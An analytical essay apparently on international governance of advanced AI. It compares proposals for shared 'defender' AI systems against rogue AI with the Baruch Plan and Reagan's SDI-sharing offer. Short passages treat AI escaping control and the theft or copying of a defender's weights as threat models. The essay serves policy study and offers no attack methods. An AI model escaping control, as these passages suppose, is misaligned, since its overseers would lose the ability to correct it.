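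Plan A is mainly meant to prevent a loss of control, but it would not use a shared defender AI. Each country's companies would go on building their own systems under shared rules. In the table, "purpose" means that the arrangement is mainly meant to deal with AI escaping control, by prevention or defence.

| Proposal | Who owns the systems | Who commands them | Who is left out | Countering rogue AI |
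|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Independent nonprofit laboratories, mostly on public money | Each laboratory, under common rules | Non-democracies, apart from some shared safety methods | Purpose, by building defenders |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (Miotti and Wasil) | The consortium | The consortium, under "democratic oversight" | Companies and states that want to build such systems alone | Purpose, by prevention |
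| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | One international body | The states behind it | National programmes | By-product of controlling a military technology |
| MacAskill's project (Forethought) | Preferably a coalition of democracies | The members, with no single country in control | Other countries, which would receive benefits and assurances | One purpose among several |
| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | A merged laboratory with funding from both governments | Both over the base model, each over its own version | Third countries | By-product |
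| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, its allies and companies | Washington, after consulting the others | China and other adversaries | By-product |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Companies and states keep their own | Their owners, under joint American and Chinese rules | Third countries have less say over the rules | Purpose, by prevention |

### A defender under joint American and Chinese command

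None of these proposals puts an AI that hunts rogue systems under joint American and Chinese command. Bengio proposes a defender AI, but his plan does not include China. Goldstein and Salib propose a shared laboratory that includes China, but it would build general-purpose models. The AI Futures Project proposes that the two governments regulate AI together, with no shared system for them to command.

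Such a defender would in some ways be harder to share than OpenSeek's models, because running it would show each government where the other's networks were weak. Goldstein and Salib's relaxed view of leaks would not apply to it either. If its methods reached a third party, they would help whoever was building the next rogue AI, and parity between Washington and Beijing would not protect against that.

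The bargain might be easier in another respect. Friedman objects that Plan A has to settle who leads in AI and who shares in the gains. An agreement on a defender built only to stop runaway systems would leave most of those questions open, and American and Chinese companies could go on competing. The two governments would still have to agree on which systems count as rogue.

Rendall and colleagues offer some support for starting with a narrow task. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if the larger schemes fail, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step. Research on controlling one's own AI is much more limited than a shared system that can shut down somebody else's, but it would require much less of either side.

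## Why did the Baruch Plan for atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international monopoly, much like the one Miotti and Wasil want for advanced AI. It proposed to hand its plants to a United Nations agency and eventually give up its bombs, provided no other country built its own. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in August 1949.

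### The consultants' plan

The offer began with a committee that Secretary of State James Byrnes set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee asked five consultants to work out a scheme. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and dam-building agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the scientific expert, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Their findings, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

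The consultants began with the most common idea, a treaty banning the bomb and inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously concluded that it would not work. Much of the process is the same for making reactor fuel and bomb explosive, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner intended. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check staff as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked.

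The consultants doubted that able people would take such a dreary job. They also doubted that inspectors would stay good at it for long, since nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. They expected Americans to resent inspectors prying into industrial secrets as much as anyone else would. Coe and Vaynman later built their theory of failed arms control on a similar point about what inspectors learn. But the consultants worried most that a system relying on inspection would make rivals suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a strong reason to start a secret project and so destroy the system.

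The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work out of national hands. This seemed possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were thought to be few. They called an activity dangerous if it helped with getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, or making a weapon from the result. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on all these activities. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the refineries, hold the stockpiles, operate the separation plants and large reactors, and do all the research on atomic explosives.

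Countries and companies would keep the safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and later building power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with other material so that it couldn't be used in bombs unless someone separated it again. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

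The Authority would do research partly because an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind them and miss new ways of cheating. Bengio's defensive laboratories would have to stay ahead for a similar reason. In both schemes, the body that protects everyone would also know the most about the dangerous technology.

### Seizure as a warning, and plants in many countries

Ownership would make violations much easier to recognise, and a monopoly on training advanced AI might do the same. Anyone but the Authority who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". Building a reactor for plutonium without the Authority would be another, and interfering with one of the Authority's own plants would be the clearest. The consultants admitted that a government might hide one illegal site, but they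 thought a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be too large to conceal. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, they suggested it might take its evidence to an international court, which could then ask the government to let inspectors in.

The red light would alert other countries to a seizure but would not stop it. The consultants doubted that the Authority could defend its plants against the host country, and thought that any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the charter to spread mines, stockpiles and plants among countries so that none had a strategic advantage. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could respond by seizing similar plants on theirs.

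In 1946 all the important atomic plants were in the United States, so other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret projects of their own. Spreading the plants among countries would have given each host a fallback if the arrangement collapsed, which, in the earlier calculation, reduces what a rival loses in a breakout. But the protection would have been uneven, because a country with no plant would have depended on those that had one, and Soviet engineers in a new plant would have had far less experience than the Americans who had built the bomb. Spreading the plants would also have created more places where somebody could make bombs.

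### What Baruch changed and what he kept

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the plan to spread plants among countries. But he loosened the ownership rules. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode's lessons for governing AI, he left mining and refining to private industry, while the consultants had wanted the Authority to do both.

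His larger change was to add "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The offences would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing an Authority plant, interfering with the Authority's work and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties in the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. He reasoned that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for debate.

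The consultants had avoided this quarrel. Their scheme relied on a warning and on other countries having plants of their own, and it left those countries to respond "alone or in concert", which required no vote. They had even suggested the Security Council, with its vetoes, as a possible overseer of the Authority. Baruch made punishment central, so it mattered a great deal who could block it.

The order of events favoured the United States more than any other feature of the plan, and it did not originate with Baruch. He offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after a control system was working and punishments were in place. The consultants had left open when the United States would give up its bombs, but they wanted control of raw materials to come first, which meant that Soviet territory would be surveyed long before America gave up a weapon. Acheson's committee, which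 included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, sent a letter with the consultants' report stressing that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

America would share its knowledge in stages too. Other governments would first receive enough to understand the proposals. The Authority would get most of the remaining science when it was created, then the industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. The first disclosures were a concession, since Acheson's committee estimated that they might save up to a year for an industrial country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. But the consultants assured their government that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed at any point in the transition.

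The transition would therefore have been very unequal. The United States would already have had bombs in store, while any other country would have had to wait for the Authority to build a plant on its soil, seize it, and then work for perhaps a year to make a bomb.

### Gromyko's counter-proposal and Bikini

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by reversing the order and proposing a convention that would ban atomic weapons first. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper account from that month in the National Library of New Zealand's collection, reports that countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations severely. Each state would punish offenders on its own territory. Gromyko also suggested two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to see that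 countries kept the agreement. The veto would apply to the whole arrangement.

The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that governments had broken, including one on poisoning wells, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, another contemporary press report. This was a strong objection, because under Gromyko's convention America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

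| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's speech | Gromyko's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the plants that make bomb material | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| When America gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls work and punishments exist | Within three months |
| Who responds to a violation | Other countries, alone or together | The United Nations, with no veto | The violator's own courts, with the Security Council overseeing |
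| What protects the others if the deal collapses | Plants spread among countries | Plants spread among countries | Nothing specific |

While the commission was discussing these proposals, American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one over a fleet of target ships on 1 July and one under water on 25 July. The tests were a public reminder that the United States was still improving a weapon it proposed to abolish. They broke no promise, because Baruch had offered to stop making bombs only once a control system was working.

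On 24 July, between the two test explosions, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Soviet Union would not accept the American plan, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). Papers Past's *Russian Plan for Control Convention* reports a speech two days later in which he argued that making atomic bombs was incompatible with using atomic energy only for peace. He had set out his terms in June, so the tests probably didn't change his answer, though they gave him a better argument.

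### The vote of December 1946

On 5 December, Baruch formally presented conclusions and recommendations that asked the permanent members of the Security Council to agree not to use the veto to shield a country from the consequences of breaking the treaty. Gromyko cabled the text to Moscow, and it survives in Russian as *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). On 17 December he withdrew from the discussions, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. He returned for the closing debate, where he surprised his colleagues by speaking in English and handing out copies of his remarks, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

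Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people at the time saw the two abstentions as a veto in effect. Talks on atomic control continued for some time but produced no agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, never got the ownership of mines and plants that the plan had proposed for the Authority.

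### Were the Soviet objections fair?

The Soviet complaint about the order of steps is well founded. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of uranium and thorium near the beginning, while the United States would have given up its bombs near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have stopped partway through, having lost little, and kept whatever it had learned about Soviet resources. They treat the early survey as part of Baruch's plan, but the consultants had also put raw materials first, because the Authority could not detect a secret programme until it knew where the uranium was. Even an honest control scheme would have needed the survey early, but it would not have required the United States to keep making bombs in the meantime.

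Baruch also attached an open-ended condition to disarmament. He told the commission that before a country gives up "winning weapons" it needs a guarantee of safety against biological weapons and gas as well, and perhaps against war itself. These remarks were not among the 14 measures he formally submitted, but a Soviet official reading them could reasonably wonder whether the United States would ever consider itself safe enough to give up its atomic weapons.

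Moscow also objected that the United States would control the majority. On paper the rules applied equally, since Washington would also have given up its veto, and only where the veto would protect violators from punishment. But the December text let the Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete and when the last one could begin. If the same twelve countries had voted on that question, Moscow could have expected to lose by about ten to two, so the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could expect friendly countries to decide when it had to disarm.

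The veto over punishment mattered less than either side suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it probably had no strategic value, because if the arrangement broke down the only real sanction was the threat of war, and a state can threaten war without a vote. Baruch could have dropped his demand to remove the veto with little harm to American security. Soviet leaders still had some reason to resist the demand, because a United Nations vote would have made a war against them look lawful.

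Soviet officials had mixed grounds for treating inspection as espionage. The Authority's geologists would have needed to enter any region where uranium might lie, and to return as their knowledge improved. Their maps of mines and railways could have served as a list of targets for the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival and the only country with atomic bombs. The consultants had tried to limit the intrusion by ruling out unpromising regions and sending doubtful cases to a court. Baruch did not mention the court in his speech or his December text, and in the latter he asked for unhindered access for the Authority's representatives. The Soviet fear was reasonable, but the government also had a secret bomb project to hide, which the inspectors would have been right to find. Soviet spies had meanwhile taken information from Los Alamos, as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales,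 2026), an article in a journal of that laboratory, recounts.

The Baruch Plan would have frozen the American lead during the transition but not in the final arrangement, under which no country would legally own atomic weapons, the material for them or the plants that make it. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project while the United States kept its stock, its plants and its experienced engineers. Nobody set a date for the end of the transition. The consultants expected the American monopoly to be largely gone within five to twenty years even without the plan, so a slow transition might have prolonged the American lead. The first Soviet test came a little over three years after Baruch's speech.

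### American doubts and motives

Many American backers of international control had modest hopes for it. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing largely on historians of the period, find that some officials valued the talks because they were popular at home and would put the blame on Moscow if they failed. Byrnes partly wanted to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Baruch and his team thought their plan was as far as the United States could safely go, and they preferred keeping the American lead without an agreement to accepting a riskier one. Zaidi and Dafoe also cite a historian who considers the plan a deliberate propaganda ploy.

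Baruch had other reasons for toughening the consultants' report. He may have wanted to protect private companies and to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated, and he disliked the idea of delivering someone else's work. These motives are hard to separate, because a negotiator who expected the Soviet Union to cheat would have written much the same plan as one who wanted it to refuse. Some of them are also compatible with a sincere offer.

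American expectations about the monopoly also shaped the offer. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed in December 1945 controlled 97 per cent of output. Its secrecy meant few people could question his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were going to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". To anyone who expected the lead to last twenty years, giving it up in 1946 would have looked foolish.

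Relations with Moscow were also getting worse. In February 1946 news broke that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets, and the diplomat George Kennan cabled from Moscow that cooperation with the Soviet government was hopeless. By the middle of the year, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Most of the talks, and the commission's vote, therefore took place after the United States had stopped expecting an agreement.

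### Would a better offer have worked?

On one reading, Washington asked for too much and offered too little, too late. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it and to begin talks on control. In September 1945 the retiring Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, proposed that the Soviet Union not build a bomb while the West shared the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promised not to use its bombs. The plan Byrnes took to Moscow that December let later stages begin before earlier ones had finished, so there was no single point at which the whole plan could stall. Each of these proposals was easier to accept than the Baruch terms that the commission voted on.

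Oppenheimer gave this reading some support. Summerscales reports that he later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He blamed his government for relying on United Nations meetings instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Summerscales also describes the Soviet government as cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before it rejected Baruch's version. But that report had the same awkward order of steps, and cautious interest in a document that nobody had formally offered is weak evidence that Stalin would have signed a treaty based on it.

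The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any agreement that could be verified. He sped up the Soviet atomic project after Hiroshima, and it continued throughout the talks. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's convention and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. The introduction to the University of Maryland's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. For decades, Stalin and his successors also resisted other proposals that would have allowed Western inspectors on Soviet soil.

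The Soviet documents also show some movement. In November 1946 Molotov cabled Stalin to suggest adding an institute for international control, which the Security Council would create. This would have kept the veto, but it was more than Gromyko had offered in June, and it suggests that Moscow saw some need to answer the charge that its ban was unenforceable. The Soviet position on the order of steps had not changed two years later, when the delegation was still arguing that quotas on atomic production would be useless until countries had prohibited the weapons.

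Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They caution that they are studying a single case and that the Soviet side is less well documented than the American. I think the evidence is good that Baruch's offer had no chance, but only suggestive that every other offer would have failed too. In 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was a most essential part of the explanation, but that Americans still had to ask why they had not succeeded.

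Baruch's terms were so lopsided that Stalin's refusal didn't show whether he would have accepted fair ones, so Washington learned little about his intentions.

### Sharing a lead in AI by stages

A government or company that was ahead in AI might offer to share a defender AI in stages, first by sharing its warnings, then by admitting inspectors, and finally by handing over joint command once everyone had shown good faith. If it kept sole command until the last stage, its rivals would have the same complaint as the Soviet Union, because they would be opening their networks to the defender early on while the leader could still use it alone or walk away.

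The leader could make the offer more believable by giving up something valuable early. For example, before asking to see the others' data centres, it could agree to upgrade the defender only with their consent, or let them switch it off. The American equivalent would have been to stop making and testing bombs during the talks. The United States would have lost some of its lead, but it would not have had to destroy any weapons before inspections began.

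The parties would also need to settle who decides that a stage is complete. A committee of the leader's allies would be no more acceptable to China than the commission of 1946 was to Moscow. If every party had to consent, the leader could delay indefinitely. A fixed date for handing over command, which the parties could postpone only by agreement, would prevent this, but the leader would then risk handing over before the safeguards were ready. The date would have to come before the rival could expect to catch up by itself, or the rival would do better to stay out.

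The leader is likely to misjudge that date. Groves's estimate was wrong by about sixteen years, and few people in Washington had the information to correct him. The people in an AI company or ministry who know most about the lead may also most want to keep it, so a government planning such an offer would want an outside opinion.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from atomic energy, most of which make sharing by stages harder. Private companies lead the work, the risks are less visible than a destroyed city, and developments are harder to verify. Extra nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A rival might therefore find even a short period of inequality hard to accept.

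Spreading the machines among members would still give each of them a fallback, but seizing a data centre would give the others much less warning than seizing an atomic plant. Baruch expected a thief to need about a year to make a bomb. A government that took over a data centre running the defender could have a working system at once, unless the weights were encrypted with keys held elsewhere. It might not need to seize anything, because it could copy the weights and leave the originals in place, whereas stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. The other members would then never get the warning the consultants had counted on.

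The consultants also thought denatured fuel would make much of the atomic industry safe to leave in national hands. But Baruch was already telling the commission that the public overestimated it, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that fuel of the kind the plan described is not technically possible. Rivals who agreed to share a defender AI because they trusted an untested lock on its weights would be taking a similar risk.

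## Why did Gorbachev not believe Reagan's offer to share missile defence?

On the afternoon of 11 October 1986, at Reykjavik in Iceland, Ronald Reagan offered to share with Mikhail Gorbachev the benefits of a shield against ballistic missiles that American laboratories were still researching. As evidence of American good faith, he brought up the atomic offer the United States had made forty years earlier in the Baruch Plan. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of the meeting, Reagan said the United States had offered to turn its nuclear weapons over to international control when it was the only country that had them and could have dictated to the whole world. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer to share the shield seriously.

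Reagan proposed sharing missile defence technology, not control of it. The United States would have designed and commanded its own shield, and his officials never decided whether the Soviet Union would get blueprints, equipment or only protection. They considered joint control but rejected it for reasons that apply fairly directly to a defender AI.

### How a leaky shield can help an attacker

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", a research programme for stopping ballistic missiles in flight, partly with weapons based in space. According to a State Department history of the arms talks, the Soviet government insisted that SDI would upset the nuclear balance and "militarize" outer space. That balance rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected this ability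 by strictly limiting each country's defences.

A missile shield that lets some warheads through can still weaken a rival's deterrent, because it is much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits to be attacked. At Reykjavik the Americans treated 4,500 as roughly half the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads, which implies a total of about 9,000. An American shield that could stop at most 1,000 warheads, a number chosen for illustration, would hardly matter if the Soviet Union fired everything, because 8,000 would still arrive. But if the United States attacked first and destroyed 8,000 warheads before they were launched, the shield could stop all of the remaining 1,000.

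Deep cuts in missiles make this worse. The attacker must destroy 89 per cent of 9,000 warheads to leave only 1,000. If both sides have halved their arsenals, it needs to destroy only 78 per cent of 4,500 to leave the same number. Submarines at sea would make either figure hard to reach, but military planners have to think about such cases. Both leaders wanted deep cuts, and Gorbachev insisted on tightening the ABM Treaty while the cuts took place.

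Reagan acknowledged in his 1983 speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Gorbachev raised the same point when they first met, at Geneva in November 1985. Reagan replied that the United States neither had nor wanted enough weapons for a disarming first strike. He was asking the other side to rely on a description of American intentions, as Acheson had with his remark about the NATO treaty.

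Some Soviet officials also feared that lasers in space could hit targets on the ground. Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, later called this concern ill-informed, and remembered the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov saying at Reykjavik that such attacks would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost.

Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat a shield easily and cheaply, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group at George Washington University that published both sides' records of the summit. He told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern and that the Soviet Union would respond with something other than a shield of its own. But the next day he said that the system would let the United States destroy the Soviet nuclear force. He may have been bluffing on one of these occasions, or he may have thought the shield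 would probably fail but been unwilling to bet his country on it. Either way, a share in it was worth little to him, because a failed shield would leave nothing to share and he doubted that the Americans would hand over a working one.

### What Reagan offered, and when it would take effect

Reagan first raised the idea of sharing missile defence within a week of his 1983 speech, when he told reporters that a future president could offer it to the Soviet Union to show that neither side needed its missiles any longer. He repeated the idea in a televised election debate in October 1984. His opponent, Walter Mondale, said he would never share America's most advanced technology with Moscow. Reagan made the offer to Gorbachev in person at Geneva, and Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Nuclear Museum's short account of the meeting.

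The most generous version of Reagan's offer was in private instructions, which his staff wrote down after a meeting of his advisers on 12 June 1986. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces them. Each side would continue its research and invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a shield until they had agreed to reduce ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the cuts. Once both sides had seen tests showing that the system worked, the side that had it would share it with the other, and eventually with "all responsible nations".

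These instructions would have given Moscow a veto, because no agreement on missiles would have meant no shield. Reagan removed the veto in his letter to Gorbachev of 25 July. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 233* (1986) contains the text he circulated beforehand. For five years, through 1991, both sides would limit themselves to research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted. They would also immediately sign a treaty requiring whichever side later decided to deploy a shield to share its benefits, provided that both agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. They would have up to two years to negotiate the details. If they failed, either side could deploy alone on six months' notice.

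The United States could therefore have presented a sharing plan at the start of 1992, failed to reach agreement, and deployed an unshared shield by the middle of 1994. Reagan's letter committed him to share the shield only if the Soviet Union gave up the missiles that were the core of its deterrent. The Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles much more than the United States, which was strong in bombers and cruise missiles. Reagan argued that these were too slow for a surprise attack, but Gorbachev asked him at Reykjavik what would happen if the missiles were gone and nuclear-armed bombers were still flying.

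| Version | What the other side would get | Condition | If the two sides disagreed about missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks to reporters, March 1983 | The defensive weapon | A future president's choice | Not discussed |
| Private instructions, June 1986 | The system | Successful tests that both sides had watched | No deployment |
| Letter, July 1986 | The benefits | Both eliminate ballistic missiles | Either could deploy alone on six months' notice |
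| Reykjavik, 11 October 1986 | The benefits, under a treaty signed at once | Both eliminate ballistic missiles | Not settled |
| Last American text at Reykjavik, 12 October 1986 | Nothing mentioned | None | Either could deploy after ten years |

### Milk factories and the word "laboratory"

Gorbachev answered Reagan's offer at the end of the afternoon session on 11 October. According to the note-taker's paraphrase, he said the United States was unwilling to give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". Sharing advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution", and he did not expect one. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

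The remark has circulated in several forms. The National Security Archive's commentary refers to "milking machines", while the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*, which drew on press reports from the time, has Gorbachev complaining that the Americans did not even share oil and gas technology. All versions make the same sound point, that a government that withholds dairy equipment for fear of strengthening its rival is unlikely to give that rival its most advanced military technology.

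Reagan tried again the next morning, proposing a binding treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he told Gorbachev that the United States would share "out of our own self-interest", because technology that everyone had would threaten no one. When Secretary of State George Shultz then listed a cooperative transition to defences among the subjects for negotiators, Gorbachev interrupted to say that the Soviet Union did not recognise the concept. He said that the United States was the side that intended to deploy SDI, and that he would not help make this possible.

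The offer raised another problem besides credibility, because a government that accepted a share in a missile defence would also be agreeing that someone could build one. In his report to the Soviet public, reprinted in the Canadian communist newspaper Pacific Tribune (1986), Gorbachev complained that the Americans wanted his country to "join the SDI" and to replace the ABM Treaty with something new.

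By the final session the two sides were close to agreeing that neither would withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years, and that both would eliminate at least their strategic missiles in that time. The last American text allowed either side to deploy defences afterwards unless the two agreed otherwise. The Soviet text called for negotiations to find "mutually acceptable solutions" after the ten years. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, which contains Reagan's own account of the summit, gives the lack of a positive commitment to allow defences after ten years as one reason for refusing the Soviet terms. In effect each government wanted its own position on defences to apply if the two failed to agree. The gap was narrower than the two texts suggest, because Gorbachev told Shultz that after ten years both sides could exercise "all sorts of rights".

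Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would make the defence available to the Soviet side "if it wants it", but neither of the texts proposed for signature mentioned sharing, so signing would not have obliged him to do it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon shows them arguing over tests. Gorbachev would allow ten years of research on space-based defences only if it stayed in the laboratory. Reagan wanted whatever the ABM Treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what that was. Reagan called it a quarrel over one word, but Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev said that if he accepted, people in Moscow would call him a fool. He also said he had heard about "gas masks and maniacs" perhaps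 ten times already, a reference to Reagan's argument that countries had kept their gas masks after outlawing poison gas, and that a shield would protect against some future madman.

Gorbachev's disbelief in the sharing offer therefore did not cause the summit to collapse. But if he had believed the offer, he would have had less reason to care where the Americans tested.

### Could Reagan have kept the promise?

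Gorbachev cited American export controls as his reason for doubting the offer, and the American files support him. In July 1986 Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, sent Reagan criteria for judging sharing schemes. One criterion in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* was that any scheme should be consistent with American technology transfer policy. That policy existed largely to keep advanced technology away from the Soviet Union, and the United States and its allies coordinated the restrictions through a standing committee known as CoCom. In 1987 the news that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, useful for making quieter submarine propellers, so angered members of Congress that some smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A president could have changed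 the rules, but he would have needed a Congress much less hostile to such exports.

Reagan also could not speak for his successors. He would leave office in January 1989, three years before the earliest deployment under his July letter and almost eight years before the end of the ten-year period discussed at Reykjavik. He told Gorbachev that future leaders might find the shield too expensive and drop it. A treaty would have bound later presidents to some extent, which Shultz saw as an advantage for the American side. In June 1986 he told Reagan that the key aim was to "lock in SDI" for later administrations. But a treaty with a withdrawal clause binds later presidents only weakly. The ABM Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice, and in 1985 the Reagan administration had adopted a broader reading of what it allowed. In 1986 Reagan also announced that the United States would no longer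 be bound by the limits in SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty that his predecessor had signed but the Senate had never approved.

Opposition inside the administration was a more immediate problem. Sharing depended on eliminating ballistic missiles, and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that this would require large increases in spending on conventional forces, according to the National Security Archive's account of the months after Reykjavik. If the chiefs had prevailed, the condition would never have been met, and Washington could have kept the shield to itself without breaking a promise. Poindexter, who had overseen the study of sharing, lost his job within weeks in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. The Archive describes his replacement as uninterested in abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev told reporters after the summit that Reagan was a virtual prisoner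 of a "military-industrial complex", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (1986). The claim was partly standard Marxist rhetoric, but it was close to the truth on this question.

The suspicion that the offer was just propaganda is harder to judge. Some of the people around Reagan valued it because it required them to give up nothing. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saying at a later meeting that the July letter "entailed no real cost to the SDI program". A White House staff message about the letter, also published by the State Department, states that SDI was not a bargaining chip and that the new agreement should accommodate the American programme. Shultz expected no decision on deployment for five or six years, so research would have taken about that long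 anyway.

Americans also doubted Gorbachev's offers. When he proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, the head of the American arms control agency called the plan "largely propaganda", according to documents that the National Security Archive (2016) released. Gorbachev was much more serious than that. His aides' notes show that he repeatedly told them before Reykjavik that he wanted to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and American analysts had failed to predict how far he would go.

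### Did Reagan mean it?

Reagan very probably meant his offer. The best evidence is his private guidance of June 1986, which he had no reason to write for show. In it he wrote that the Soviets opposed SDI "because they genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", and asked for a new initiative to counter that fear. In a later directive, in the National Security Archive's collection, he recalled that he began work on the July letter wanting to make his sharing offer formal. He had also been saying much the same about sharing since 1983, when it brought him some ridicule and no diplomatic benefit.

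Reagan's officials seem to have weakened his offer between June and July. In June he wanted to share the system after joint tests, with no deployment before an agreement. The July proposal he sent to Moscow offered "benefits" on a condition the Soviet Union was likely to reject, and kept the US right to deploy alone. The available documents do not show who made each change, and Reagan approved the result. But Gorbachev was negotiating with the US government, and Reagan's sincerity was a poor guide to what it would do.

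The National Security Archive asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had simply accepted. Reagan would have been under pressure to deliver, with strong public support in both countries but a probable "firestorm" from the American military and foreign policy establishment. Accepting would have been a clever move if the offer had come without conditions, but under the terms of the July letter, Gorbachev would have had to accept American deployment in 1994 if the talks failed. The June version, which included a veto, would have been a much better and much safer way for Moscow to test Reagan's sincerity, but the Soviet government apparently never saw it.

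By the end of October Gorbachev had moved much closer to the American position on research. The National Security Archive's notes of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, show him discussing tests in the air and at ground sites, though still not in space. He was conceding the point over which the summit had failed, but he still did not believe Reagan's offer to share.

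### Why the officials rejected joint control

In December 1985, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had written to him with a more radical idea, that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the space-based defences. This proposal was the closest the Cold War came to joint control of a defender. It would have addressed Gorbachev's main fear, that the Americans would use the shield to cover a first strike, because they could not have done so without Soviet agreement.

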